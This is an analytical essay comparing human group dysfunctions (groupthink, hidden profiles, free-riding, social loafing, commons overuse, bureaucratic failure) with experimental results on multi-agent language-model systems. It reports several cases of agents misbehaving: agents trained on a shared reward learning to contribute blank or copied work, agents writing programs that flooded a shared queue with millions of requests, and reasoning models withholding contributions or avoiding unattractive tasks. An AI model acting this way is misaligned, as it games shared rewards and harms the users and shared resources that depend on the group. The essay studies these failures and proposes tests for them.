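2. Wish for unanimity: members want to agree more than they want to appraise the options realistically.
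3. Symptoms: members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees and put pressure on dissenters. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.
4. Defects: the group considers few options and objectives, never re-examines the ones it chose or rejected, searches poorly for information, uses it selectively and makes no contingency plans.
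5. Result: the decision will probably fail.

The record of an agent group's run can easily show the last two steps, but the first two distinguish groupthink from other bad decision-making.

### Tests on people

Most of the early support for groupthink came from case studies in which researchers looked for its symptoms in known disasters. In 1989, Esser and a colleague examined the space shuttle Challenger accident and found twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as contradicted it. But they had no comparison group, and acknowledged that any theory of poor decision-making might have fitted equally well. Aldag and Fuller add that none of the statements showed how cohesive the group was.

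Philip Tetlock and colleagues made a more careful attempt in 1992, comparing ten historical decisions with descriptions of ideal types of group. They agreed with Janis about which of his cases were groupthink, but found that the wish to agree was strongly linked to faults in the group's organisation and procedures, and only weakly to cohesion or stress. They proposed a simpler model that left out cohesion and stress. Esser also describes a study of the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. The jury met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms, which the researchers attributed mainly to its methodical procedure.

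Laboratory tests have also found little evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, student teams whose leaders welcomed other views suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the students already knew one another made no difference. In 1978, John Courtright told some teams that their members were compatible and others that they would probably dislike one another. His only significant finding was that the teams told they were compatible disagreed less when he also asked them to cooperate and said that time was short.

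Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, found that moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions. Very cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst, as Janis would expect. But the analysis used redefined categories of cohesion, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In defence of the theory, students who meet for an experiment may never become as close as a president's inner circle.

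Aldag and Fuller conclude that groupthink theory has inspired useful research but lacks consistent empirical support. Esser is less critical, but agrees that research has not kept pace with the theory's popularity. In *Organizational Tonypandy*, Fuller and Aldag (1998) openly play devil's advocate and call the whole experience with groupthink "an unfortunate episode". Rose (2011) writes in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

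Psychologists have not agreed on what process produces groupthink in people, so we can't yet establish that agents fail by the same process. Suppose five planning agents never consider a second option, and their developer calls this groupthink. If Janis is right, the developer should worry about how closely the agents identify with their group. If Tetlock is right, that hardly matters, and the group needs a better procedure, such as listing three options before comparing any of them.

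### Facts that only one member knows

Hidden profiles are a firmer basis for comparison because the experimenter decides who knows what and which answer is right. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced them in a 1985 experiment in which groups of students chose a student body president.

Suppose four people must choose between candidates A and B, and every fact counts equally. All four know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also knows one fact in favour of B that nobody else knows. Each person therefore sensibly prefers A, by three facts to one. If they pooled everything, they would have three facts for A and four for B.

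Pooling everything is harder than it sounds. If each person mentions any given fact he or she knows with a probability of 0.7, a fact that all four know will come up with probability

1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.99

while a fact that only one person knows has a probability of 0.7. All four facts for B will come up only 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, of the time. Even if people mention 90 per cent of what they know, the figure is only 66 per cent. Stasser and Titus later used this kind of calculation to explain why discussion favours shared facts. Nobody in the example wants unanimity or fears disagreement.

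In August 2026, Anthropic reported a version in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of the best model, Mythos 5, gave the right option a majority about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Those models did worse than chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the other models could interpret the evidence once they had it.

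Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people either never mention unshared facts or do not press them once a consensus has formed. The outcomes clearly match, but success rates alone are not enough to tell which of these the agents did. An experimenter could count how many decisive facts appear in each discussion. If the facts are missing, the agents need a reason to volunteer them, whereas if they do appear, the problem is how the other agents weigh them.

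*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of agents do better when they know who the experts are. Groups of older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, did a version of the student president task in which each agent was the expert on one candidate. Their rankings had 66 per cent more error than the expert benchmark when the agents did not know who the experts were, and 17 per cent more when they did. The second figure has a standard error of about 18 points, so the remaining gap could be chance. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that people share more of what they alone know when the group recognises who knows what. The same condition therefore seems to help both agents and people, although the improvement among agents is only about twice its standard error.

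Making agents more trusting would help a group use a decisive fact that only one member holds, but it would make the group easier to deceive. Anthropic also tested an agent that chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, which suggests that a model can learn when to trust a source as well as how much.

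### Deferring to a mistaken expert

In a hidden profile, one member's knowledge counts for too little. Huang and colleagues produced the opposite failure, in which one agent's opinion counted for too much. Five agents dealt in turn with a medical case, such as a patient with severe pneumonia:

1. The first added risk scores.
2. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, which in the pneumonia case was a combination of antibiotics.
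3. The third played a senior clinician who distrusts "paper data", and recommended the wrong treatment, a single antibiotic.
4. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and similar problems.
5. The fifth wrote the final plan.

In half of the 20 runs, the last two agents also received text that described the third agent as highly experienced but warned that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was right in all ten runs without this text and wrong in all ten runs with it. In the runs with the text, the fourth agent also supported the wrong treatment every time. If the text made no difference, the probability that all ten errors would occur in the runs with it would be about 1 in 185,000.

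The text clearly had an effect, but the effect may not have been deference. An agent receives background information and instructions in the same form. When a developer mentions a clinician's experience, a model trained to follow instructions may treat this as a hint that the experience should count, and act on it. A junior doctor can know that a colleague is senior without having been given such a hint.

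A third possibility is that the final agent confused another agent's role with its own. In an excerpt from a run with the text, it recommends the single antibiotic because this "aligns with my experience", and reports very high confidence. An agent that was deferring would probably cite the senior clinician's experience, but this one wrote as if it were the senior clinician.

An experimenter could separate deference from obedience by moving the description out of the instructions and into the third agent's own message. An agent that defers to status should still be swayed, but one that follows its developer's hints should be swayed much less. Describing the guideline agent as equally experienced would also help. Some deference is reasonable, since an experienced clinician's opinion is evidence, but here the final agent also had the guidelines and local figures showing 15 per cent resistance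 to this type of antibiotic. In an excerpt from a run without the text, it cited both when rejecting the plan.

### False consensus in medical groups

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for failures that arise without a planted error like the one Huang and colleagues used. They studied six systems in which agents take the roles of medical specialists, discuss a case and combine their answers. They use "false consensus" to mean agreement that nobody has independently checked. Psychologists usually use the term for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views.

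Two clinical experts independently labelled 360 logs using a list of ten failures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was a kappa of 0.76, so the definitions are reasonably clear. This agreement does not show that the failures caused wrong diagnoses. An AI auditor then applied the list to 14,400 cases. It missed few failures, but in a validation sample, experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures it flagged.

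| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views in discussion | 98.4% |
| A specialist agent shows no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The group relies on a role's authority | 28.8% |
| The group contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.5% |
| The group ignores contradictions between its members' arguments | 5.5% |
| An incorrect majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.1% |

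The first figure is the most striking but probably the least useful, because if almost every case contains repetition, repetition cannot explain why only some cases go wrong. The failure measured by the last figure is only possible when a minority has the right answer to begin with, so the rate among those cases must be higher than that figure.

Reliance on authority is more informative. In one example, two specialists looking at a pelvic scan kept to answer A, but the agent that combined the opinions chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. Zhu and colleagues ran each system with one underlying model at a time, so the "radiologist" was the same model as the other agents with a different job title. Deferring to it is therefore different from deferring to a radiologist in a hospital, which might be sensible because that person has spent years learning to read scans. The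 title may draw out relevant knowledge, but the second row of the table shows that it often does not.

The auditor found reliance on authority in 35 per cent of first attempts to combine the opinions and 69 per cent of third attempts. Zhu and colleagues say that the bias strengthens as the rounds go on. The increase could also occur because easy cases finish early and only the disputed ones reach a third round. Comparing the first and third rounds of the same cases would show which explanation is right. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how often hospital teams would show the same failures under the same definitions.

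### Ignoring an expert who is right

Pappu and colleagues also studied groups with one real expert. In one task, from a well-known exercise about a crash landing on the moon, four agents ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival. One agent had NASA's explanation of how useful each item was. After four rounds of discussion, a majority vote decided the group's answer.

The group's ranking had 79 per cent more error than the expert's own. Telling the other members who the expert was did not help, even with prompts designed to make them defer. The group's excess error was then 82 per cent. In a similar task about a fire at sea, the excess was 56 per cent without this information and 59 per cent with it.

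The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised between the expert's opinion and their own. In one, the expert explained why a portable heater was not worth moving up the list, and another agent proposed moving it up a little as a compromise. Suppose the expert correctly ranks the heater 13th, everyone else ranks it 5th, and the group takes the average. A group of two puts it 9th, a group of four 7th and a group of eight 6th. The error grows from 4 places to 6 and then 7, because the expert's ranking counts for less in the average with each new member. Pappu and colleagues did find that larger groups fell further behind their expert.

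Groups that compromised more also did worse on the moon and student president tasks, but there was no significant relationship on the sea task. When one agent tried to sabotage the group with the worst possible ranking, the result hardly suffered, perhaps because the others' compromises diluted that agent's opinion too.

Pappu and colleagues then gave groups of stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard AI tests. Their main result is that groups scored 6 to 41 per cent below their best member, but this depends on an unusual definition of "best member".

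| Percentage correct | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Group, expert not named | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Group, expert named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

The headline compares the second row with the last, which describes an imaginary member who gives the right answer whenever anyone in the group has it. Part of that member's score is luck, because on a question with four options, at least one of four agents guessing at random will be right 68 per cent of the time. Compared with the best actual model, groups fell short by only 0.5 to 2 points on four tests, and by 10.5 points on MATH-500.

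In the table from Pappu and colleagues, groups that knew who the expert was had a shortfall of 4 to 24 per cent. The researchers write that the shortfall of 6 to 41 per cent persists in such groups, but that range comes from groups that did not know. The groups that knew also beat the best single model on four of the five tests. However, the experimenters chose the expert for each question by checking which models did best on it, which a real group could not do.

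Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human groups reliably matched an expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. The agents did not do this on the survival tasks, which suggests that people and agents respond differently to knowing who the expert is. On the standard tests, though, naming the expert usually helped. The contrast with humans is still tentative because the survival tasks used older, weaker models and no people took part.

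Agents followed a mistaken authority in one experiment and diluted a real expert's judgment in another. The tasks may explain much of this difference. Agents can compromise on a ranking but not on a choice between two treatments. A single agent also wrote the final treatment plan, while the survival groups voted. These results don't support a general rule that agents defer too much or too little.

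### Whether any of this needs a cohesive group

None of these experiments varied cohesion, and most of the results can be explained without it. Unshared facts can go unmentioned by chance. In the clinical pipeline, each agent acted once and passed its work on, so the agents hardly formed a group. The medical systems were designed to produce a single agreed answer, which explains the agreement without assuming a wish for unanimity.

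The compromises over the survival rankings come closest to what Janis described. No agent had to give way, because a majority vote would settle the matter, but agents still looked for a middle position. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is partly responsible, but they did not compare these models with versions without that training. Even if they are right, such agents would readily agree with anyone, whereas Janis's groups unite against outsiders.

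A direct test could follow Callaway and Esser. Half of the groups would have a record of successful work together, and half would have no shared history. Only some groups in each half would have a methodical procedure. If a shared history made agents raise fewer objections and make worse decisions, especially without a procedure, "groupthink" would be a reasonable name for the failure.

Until someone finds such an effect, Tetlock's simpler model is a better guide to agent groups, because a group can be isolated and badly organised whether or not its members feel any attachment. Zhu and colleagues describe such a case, in which an agent looking at a pathology image chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The others built on that description instead of checking the image, and the group unanimously settled on a wrong answer. Making every agent look at the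 image before reading the discussion, or assigning one of them to dissent, might have prevented this.

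## Free-riding and overuse of shared resources

In free-riding, each member of a group gains by holding back, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. The agents that failed to pool their facts, by contrast, had nothing to gain by keeping quiet. Studies of agents sometimes use "free-riding" loosely, for failures that look more like two other human problems, social loafing and the overuse of a commons.

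### Free-riding, loafing and overgrazing

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group will usually not voluntarily provide a public good, such as a lighthouse, even if every member wants it, because those who do not pay also benefit.

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Each of *N* players receives *e* units and puts some amount *c<sub>i</sub>* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by α and divides it equally among all the players, so player *i* ends up with

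π<sub>*i*</sub> = (*e* − *c<sub>i</sub>*) + α(*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

Suppose four players have 10 units each, the multiplier is 1.6, and each player contributes everything or nothing.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| None | – | 10 | 40 |

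Each unit a player puts in the pot returns only 1.6/4 = 0.4 units to that player. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 units, whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is more than 1 but less than the number of players.

Social loafing is a drop in effort when people work together. In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that men pulling a rope as a group exerted less force than the sum of their individual pulls. Part of that loss comes from poor coordination, since people do not all pull at the same instant. In 1979 the psychologist Bibb Latané and colleagues isolated the loss due to reduced effort by asking people to shout or clap, and leading some of them to believe that others were joining in when they were alone. These people made less noise than when they knew they were alone, so they were trying less hard.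 Loafing need not be calculated, and it tends to shrink when others can tell how much each person did.

In a commons, unlike a public good, whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this. Suppose four users share a stock of 16 units, and a restrained user takes 2 while a greedy one takes 4. If all four show restraint, 8 units remain and grow back to 16. If one is greedy, 6 remain and grow back to only 13.5, so a restrained user's share falls from 2 to about 1.7 in the next round. If all four are greedy, nothing remains to grow back.

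### Ostrom's evidence

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people can share a commons without ruining it, although Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay had made ruin sound inevitable. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and then moved one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones.

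Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features. They set clear limits on who could use the resource, and the users could change the rules. The users, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating, and penalties started small. Hardin's pasture, by contrast, was open to anyone and had no rules. Ostrom also described failures, including other Turkish fishing grounds. Her cases were not a random sample, so we cannot infer from them how often people succeed, but they show that many communities have managed a commons for centuries without privatising it or handing it to the state.

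In repeated public goods games in the laboratory, people typically contribute a fair amount at first and then give less as the rounds go on, but contributions can stay high if players can punish or reward one another. An agent group that overuses a resource therefore resembles a group of people without rules or sanctions.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones in a single-round, four-player public goods game in which the pot doubled. Each model played 100 times.

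| Model family | Contributed, ordinary version | Contributed, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

The two versions can differ in their training as well as in how much they reason. A better-controlled test used only GPT-4o and made it work through the decision in steps. It contributed 96 per cent of the time with one step and 33 per cent with fifteen. However, GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the decline may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than their number.

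Li and Shirado compare this with a finding that people who decide quickly in such games give more than people who take their time. Psychologists still dispute that finding, so it is weak evidence that the same process is at work in models and people. A simpler explanation is that keeping everything earns the most in a single round, and a model that reasons well is more likely to work this out. The Claude result shows, however, that a model can reason and still contribute.

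In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less and less when it played with o1. These outcomes clearly match those of human free-riding.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent chose between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment with the same kind of choice.

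| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" fits the o1 models. It fits o3-mini less well, because that model's average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning across its three settings. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly contributed about half its tokens whatever happened. The o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini figures each come from a single run, so the differences between them mean little.

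Even where agents gave as much as people, they kept contributions up differently. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. In this game, a reward moves one token from one player to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The agents' method destroyed fewer tokens but relied less on deterring free-riders, so Llama's result matches people's in outcome but probably not in process.

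These models are now old. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This is evidence against a general trend towards selfishness, although cooperation is easier with a single partner, who can retaliate directly, than in a group where nobody can single out the free-rider.

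### Giving whatever the stakes

An agent that always contributes can also be a problem. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five newer models in a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability *p*.

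Meeting the target costs each player 20 units and leaves them with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. At a risk of 10 per cent that average is 36, so the group does better to save its money, but at 90 per cent it is 4, so the group does better to meet the target. The two options leave players with the same average amount when the risk is 50 per cent.

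People respond to the risk. In the original experiment, published in 2008 with the same rules, half the groups met the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one in ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Four of Huynh and colleagues' five models gave roughly their equal share at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and every unit given was lost. On this evidence, risk does not affect these agents' contributions in the way it affects people's.

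The standard prompt may have encouraged this, since it included two hints at an equal split and the statement that the group "must" reach the target. But neutral wording made little difference. Telling each agent that only its own cash mattered reduced giving at zero risk in most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at each level of risk, yet contributed the same amount regardless. They therefore seem to split costs equally out of habit. This looks like public spirit when the danger is real, but they also contribute when there is no danger and the money seems wasted.

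Copying successful agents could spread free-riding. Members of a group share the same pool and face the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes least ends up with the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated a single group of six agents that imitated higher earners. The model that contributed least came to dominate, and the group met its target less often. In a larger population that formed new groups at random, the model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high, probably because its earnings now also depended on how often its groups succeeded.

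Willis and colleagues instructed models to write either selfish or collective strategies as computer programs, then simulated 512 users who copied better-earning assistants. In larger groups, selfish programs took over and total earnings were low. This seems to conflict with Huynh and colleagues' result, but Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing one good, while Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the multiplier is always 2, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only one thirty-second in a group of 64.

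This agrees with Olson's expectation about large groups, and with a 1988 experiment in which Mark Isaac and James Walker found that group size affected people mainly through this shrinking return. The condition match is limited, because the selfishness came from the instructions and the imitation rule favored whichever behavior earned more.

### Fisheries, servers and queues

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known commons experiment with agents. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five agents running on the same model harvest a shared resource for up to 12 simulated months. Each month they privately decide how much to take, then discuss. The sustainability threshold is the most they can take together without reducing next month's stock. For example, if a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the remaining stock doubles each month,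 the threshold is 50 tonnes, or 10 per agent.

Few models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. Hardin's herdsmen, in contrast, foresee the damage, and each still adds another animal because the others share the loss. Both groups deplete the shared resource, but an agent that cannot work out how much it can sustainably harvest is making a mistake rather than free-riding. An enforced quota would protect the resource in both cases, while explaining the arithmetic would help only the agent that had got it wrong. The paper cites a study in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences did use a common resource more sustainably.

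Huang and colleagues built a commons in which an agent gains by asking for more. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each asks for between 2 and 8 units. If the total request *X* is more than 20, the server gives each agent its request multiplied by (20/*X*)². If all five agents raise their requests from 4 units to 8, the amount each receives falls from 4 units to 2.

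The rule still makes a large request the best choice for each agent. If the other four ask for 4 units, an agent that asks for 8 gets about 5.6 and leaves the others with 2.8. If the other four ask for 8, the first agent to cut its request to 4 gets about 1.2 instead of 2.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts for five rounds each. One prioritized the agent's own output, another prioritized avoiding an overload, and the third set no priority. Overloads persisted under all three prompts but were less severe under the second and third. Huang and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons and say that some agents refused to cut back, hoping others would.

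That explanation fits the prompt that put the agent's own output first. But agents that put the server first had no reason to gamble that others would hold back. They could not negotiate, so they may have failed to agree on who should cut back and by how much. This would be the case Hogg describes, in which the result looks like free-riding although no agent is free-riding. Telling each agent that its fair share is 4 units would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would solve the coordination problem without increasing the reward for restraint.

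In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A person redialling a busy phone line behaves similarly but soon tires, whereas the programs could keep sending requests with almost no effort from the agents that wrote them.

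Repeated requests clogged the system that the senders were trying to use, as happened on the internet in 1986. Anthropic attributes the flood partly to agents making the same choice, and suggests a shared forum where they could agree on a protocol. Hardin's account requires that the agents knew their requests were crowding out those of others, and Anthropic does not report whether they did.

The problem already exists outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues describe how AI crawlers, programs that collect training data from the web, competed to download from small code-hosting sites and accidentally took some of them down.

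### Work that nobody wants

Huang and colleagues also looked for agents that leave unpleasant work to others. Three agents had five rounds to divide three tasks, each with a stated reward and duration. Each agent could hold only one task, and a run failed unless every task had exactly one agent at the end. They ran each of six conditions three times.

| Reward divided by time, for each task | Prompt warned that unassigned tasks meant failure | Failed runs |
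|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 2, 1 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1, 1.5 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2, 1 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1, 1.5 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2, 0.25 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

All three runs failed when two of the tasks were unattractive, and Huang and colleagues conclude that unequal tasks greatly increase the risk. But two of three runs also failed in the first row, which had no very unattractive task. Their measure of inequality, the gap between the best and worst task, is 1 in both the first row and the last.

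In the conditions with the warning, which make a fairer comparison, five of six runs failed when at least one task paid 0.25, and one of six failed when none did. If the bad tasks made no difference, a gap like that would arise by chance about one time in 25. The bad tasks therefore probably cause failures, though 12 runs is a small sample.

It is less certain why the agents delayed. They put off claiming the bad tasks in the hope that another agent would take them, as people do with the washing-up. But the prompts gave each agent a reward-seeking persona, and the warning was only that "the system fails", not that the agents would lose anything. An agent that took the warning literally could hold out for a better task at no risk to itself.

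### Loafing without a measure of effort

Two recent studies apply Ringelmann's and Latané's ideas to agents, but neither shows that agents try less hard in groups.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much separate evidence a group provides. If the answers of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

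independent agents. With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.85, this comes to about 1.2. Small Qwen models reached a ceiling of about that size when they debated hard multiple-choice questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that the same kind of curve also fits classic data on human groups. But Ringelmann's men pulled less hard, while each of these agents wrote a full answer that happened to repeat the others'. Two quite different processes can follow the same curve.

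Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, showed models a false consensus among invented reviewers and called the result "cognitive loafing". With two reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one test of general assistance fell from 100 to 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. In one condition, 68 per cent of the models' private reasoning was valid, but only 23 per cent of the final answers were right. In many of those cases the model had done the work and then gave the crowd's answer, which is conformity, whereas loafing would mean skipping the work. Shehata and Li also describe cases in which the model disengaged from the task, and these are better candidates for loafing.

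Latané's method would suit agents well. Researchers could give an agent the same problem under two conditions, telling it either that it is working alone or that four others will also answer and only the combined result will count. The agent would never see another answer, so it could not conform to one. If it reasoned less, checked less and made more mistakes when told it was in a group, it would be accurate to call this "loafing".

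Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, avoid calling agents loafers or free-riders because they think these categories depend on social and mental mechanisms that agents lack. This is a reasonable objection to "loafing", which refers to effort, but it seems too strict for free-riding, which economists define by payoffs.

### What effort costs an agent

People shirk because work takes time, tires them or bores them. In most of these experiments, the burden on the agent is only a number in the prompt. An agent that writes "I contribute 0" does about as much computation as one that writes "I contribute 20", and Huang and colleagues' agents never had to carry out the tasks they avoided. Such experiments can show how a model responds to a burden described in a prompt, but they can't show whether it would avoid work it actually had to do.

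With a limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, helping the group comes closer to a real sacrifice. Suppose four coding agents each have 100,000 tokens to finish their own feature, and all four benefit if one of them uses 20,000 to repair the shared tests. That agent may then run out before it finishes its feature. Researchers could tighten the limit and see whether agents stop making repairs. Even then, the owner pays for the tokens, so the limit matters to the agent only because it affects the task.

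Communication can also be a contribution that takes effort. Anthropic observes that passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it. An agent that stops to write a clear explanation for its colleagues may therefore give up as much work as it saves one of them, although the explanation could still be worthwhile if several of them use it.

Training provides the most convincing counterpart to the burden of effort. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes agents that contribute almost nothing but receive equal credit because the whole group shares one reward. This is Olson's free-rider problem, but here it also changes the model, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before the reward.

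*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports free-riding in a system where one agent planned and another carried out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or copied the plan. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and checked how much the next message changed. After training, the reasoning agent's messages had far less influence than the planner's.

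They traced part of the problem to a formula that divided the training signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter one and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore favours short conversations unless the longer one has a correspondingly stronger signal, although nobody intended this. An agent that contributes nothing helps to keep a conversation short. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after it.

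Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded each step for its influence on later steps, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With all these changes, accuracy reached 78.4 per cent. The condition match is promising, because crediting individual steps resembles making each person's output identifiable, which reduces loafing in people. The process match is only partial, because the two agents were copies trained as one model, and neither could gain at the other's expense.

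Keeping track of who contributes can also make a group less productive. Heo and colleagues had four agents play a cooking game, sometimes with one that secretly misbehaved. Prompting the others to work out who was causing problems helped against the hardest type of misbehaviour to spot, but when every agent was behaving well, the same prompt cut the team's output by 37.5 per cent.

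## Turf wars, rigid roles and ethics in agent organisations

An organisation can fail even when all its members work hard. They may fight over who controls a job, follow a rule that no longer serves its purpose, or leave a problem for somebody else. Social scientists explain these failures in quite different ways, and researchers have produced something like each failure in groups of AI agents.

### Three failures of human organisations

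The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that government departments are territorial because their responsibilities overlap and keep shifting, so one department's new project can threaten another's importance. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson put more weight on autonomy, arguing that agencies want a job that no rival shares and sometimes turn down extra work to protect it. Both explanations assume that a department lasts for years and has something to lose, such as its budget or independence.

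The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1940 how officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself, which he called the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, because he had left the country, even though he had left as a member of Byrd's American expedition. Merton argued that bureaucracies train officials to follow rules carefully and make their careers depend on it, so officials gradually come to value following rules for its own sake.

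Diffusion of responsibility is the idea that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students in separate rooms discussed college life over headphones and heard one speaker, who was actually a recording, seem to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. The usual explanation, which *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeats, is that each extra bystander weakens everyone's sense of responsibility and makes it easier to assume that somebody else will act.

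Logicians also use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for shared blame. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, either could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved that a group can rule out such diffusion only by letting one member decide alone, though the group may elect that member. Their result concerns who is to blame, whereas Darley and Latané studied whether anyone acts.

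### Three agents and one program

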